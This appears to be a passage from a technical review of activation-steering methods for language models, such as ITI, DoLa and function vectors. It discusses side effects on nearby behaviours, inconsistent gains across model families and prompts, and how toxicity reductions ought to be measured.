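Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, distinguish general abilities, such as fluency and exam knowledge, from control properties, which are behaviours close to the target that should stay the same. For instance, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. They tested five methods for reducing unnecessary refusals and for making answers faithful to a supplied text. None of the experiments concerned toxicity or used head-level ITI. However, two of the methods add a mean-difference vector or a probe's weight vector, the same kinds of direction that ITI and ITI-c use.

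Steering mostly achieved its aim and largely preserved general abilities and control properties under ordinary conditions. It preserved the control properties much less well under adversarial prompts and misleading context.

In the original ITI paper, Li and colleagues checked for side effects on coherence and MMLU accuracy, but not on behaviours close to truthfulness. Goyal and Daumé list only the coherence check in their survey of earlier work, which is slightly too harsh. For detoxification, sensible control properties would be the ability to discuss minority groups without insulting them and the ability to recognise toxic statements. MAT-Steer's ToxiGen test covers the second, so it would be useful alongside a test of the model's own writing.

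### Uneven effects across models and prompts

A steering method that works on the models in its original paper may fail on others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods, not including ITI, on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement or got worse.

One of them, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual by favouring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. It raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26% to 32%, but made no difference to Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B and lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 39% to 37%. DoLa's developers had reported results only for the first LLaMA family. ITI was also developed on LLaMA-7B, and it too brought only a small multiple-choice gain on LLaMA-2-7B.

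Another method in the study, function vectors, is closer to ITI because it builds its vector from the outputs of selected attention heads. It ranks the heads by their causal effect on a task, such as giving the antonym of a word, and adds their average outputs at one layer. Da Silva and colleagues searched over layers and numbers of heads, but results still varied widely between models. Choosing heads by a causal measure, as *CausalDetox* does, therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a new model.

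Effects can vary just as much between prompts for the same model. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that CAA's effect differed greatly between inputs, and that some concepts could not be steered at all. ITI's effect was similarly uneven across question categories in IBM's truthfulness demonstration.

An average toxicity score can hide the same pattern. If ITI lowered the score by 0.3 on half the prompts and raised it by 0.1 on the other half, the average would still fall by 0.1. Counting the prompts on which toxicity rises would reveal this, if researchers sample enough continuations of each prompt to separate a real increase from chance.
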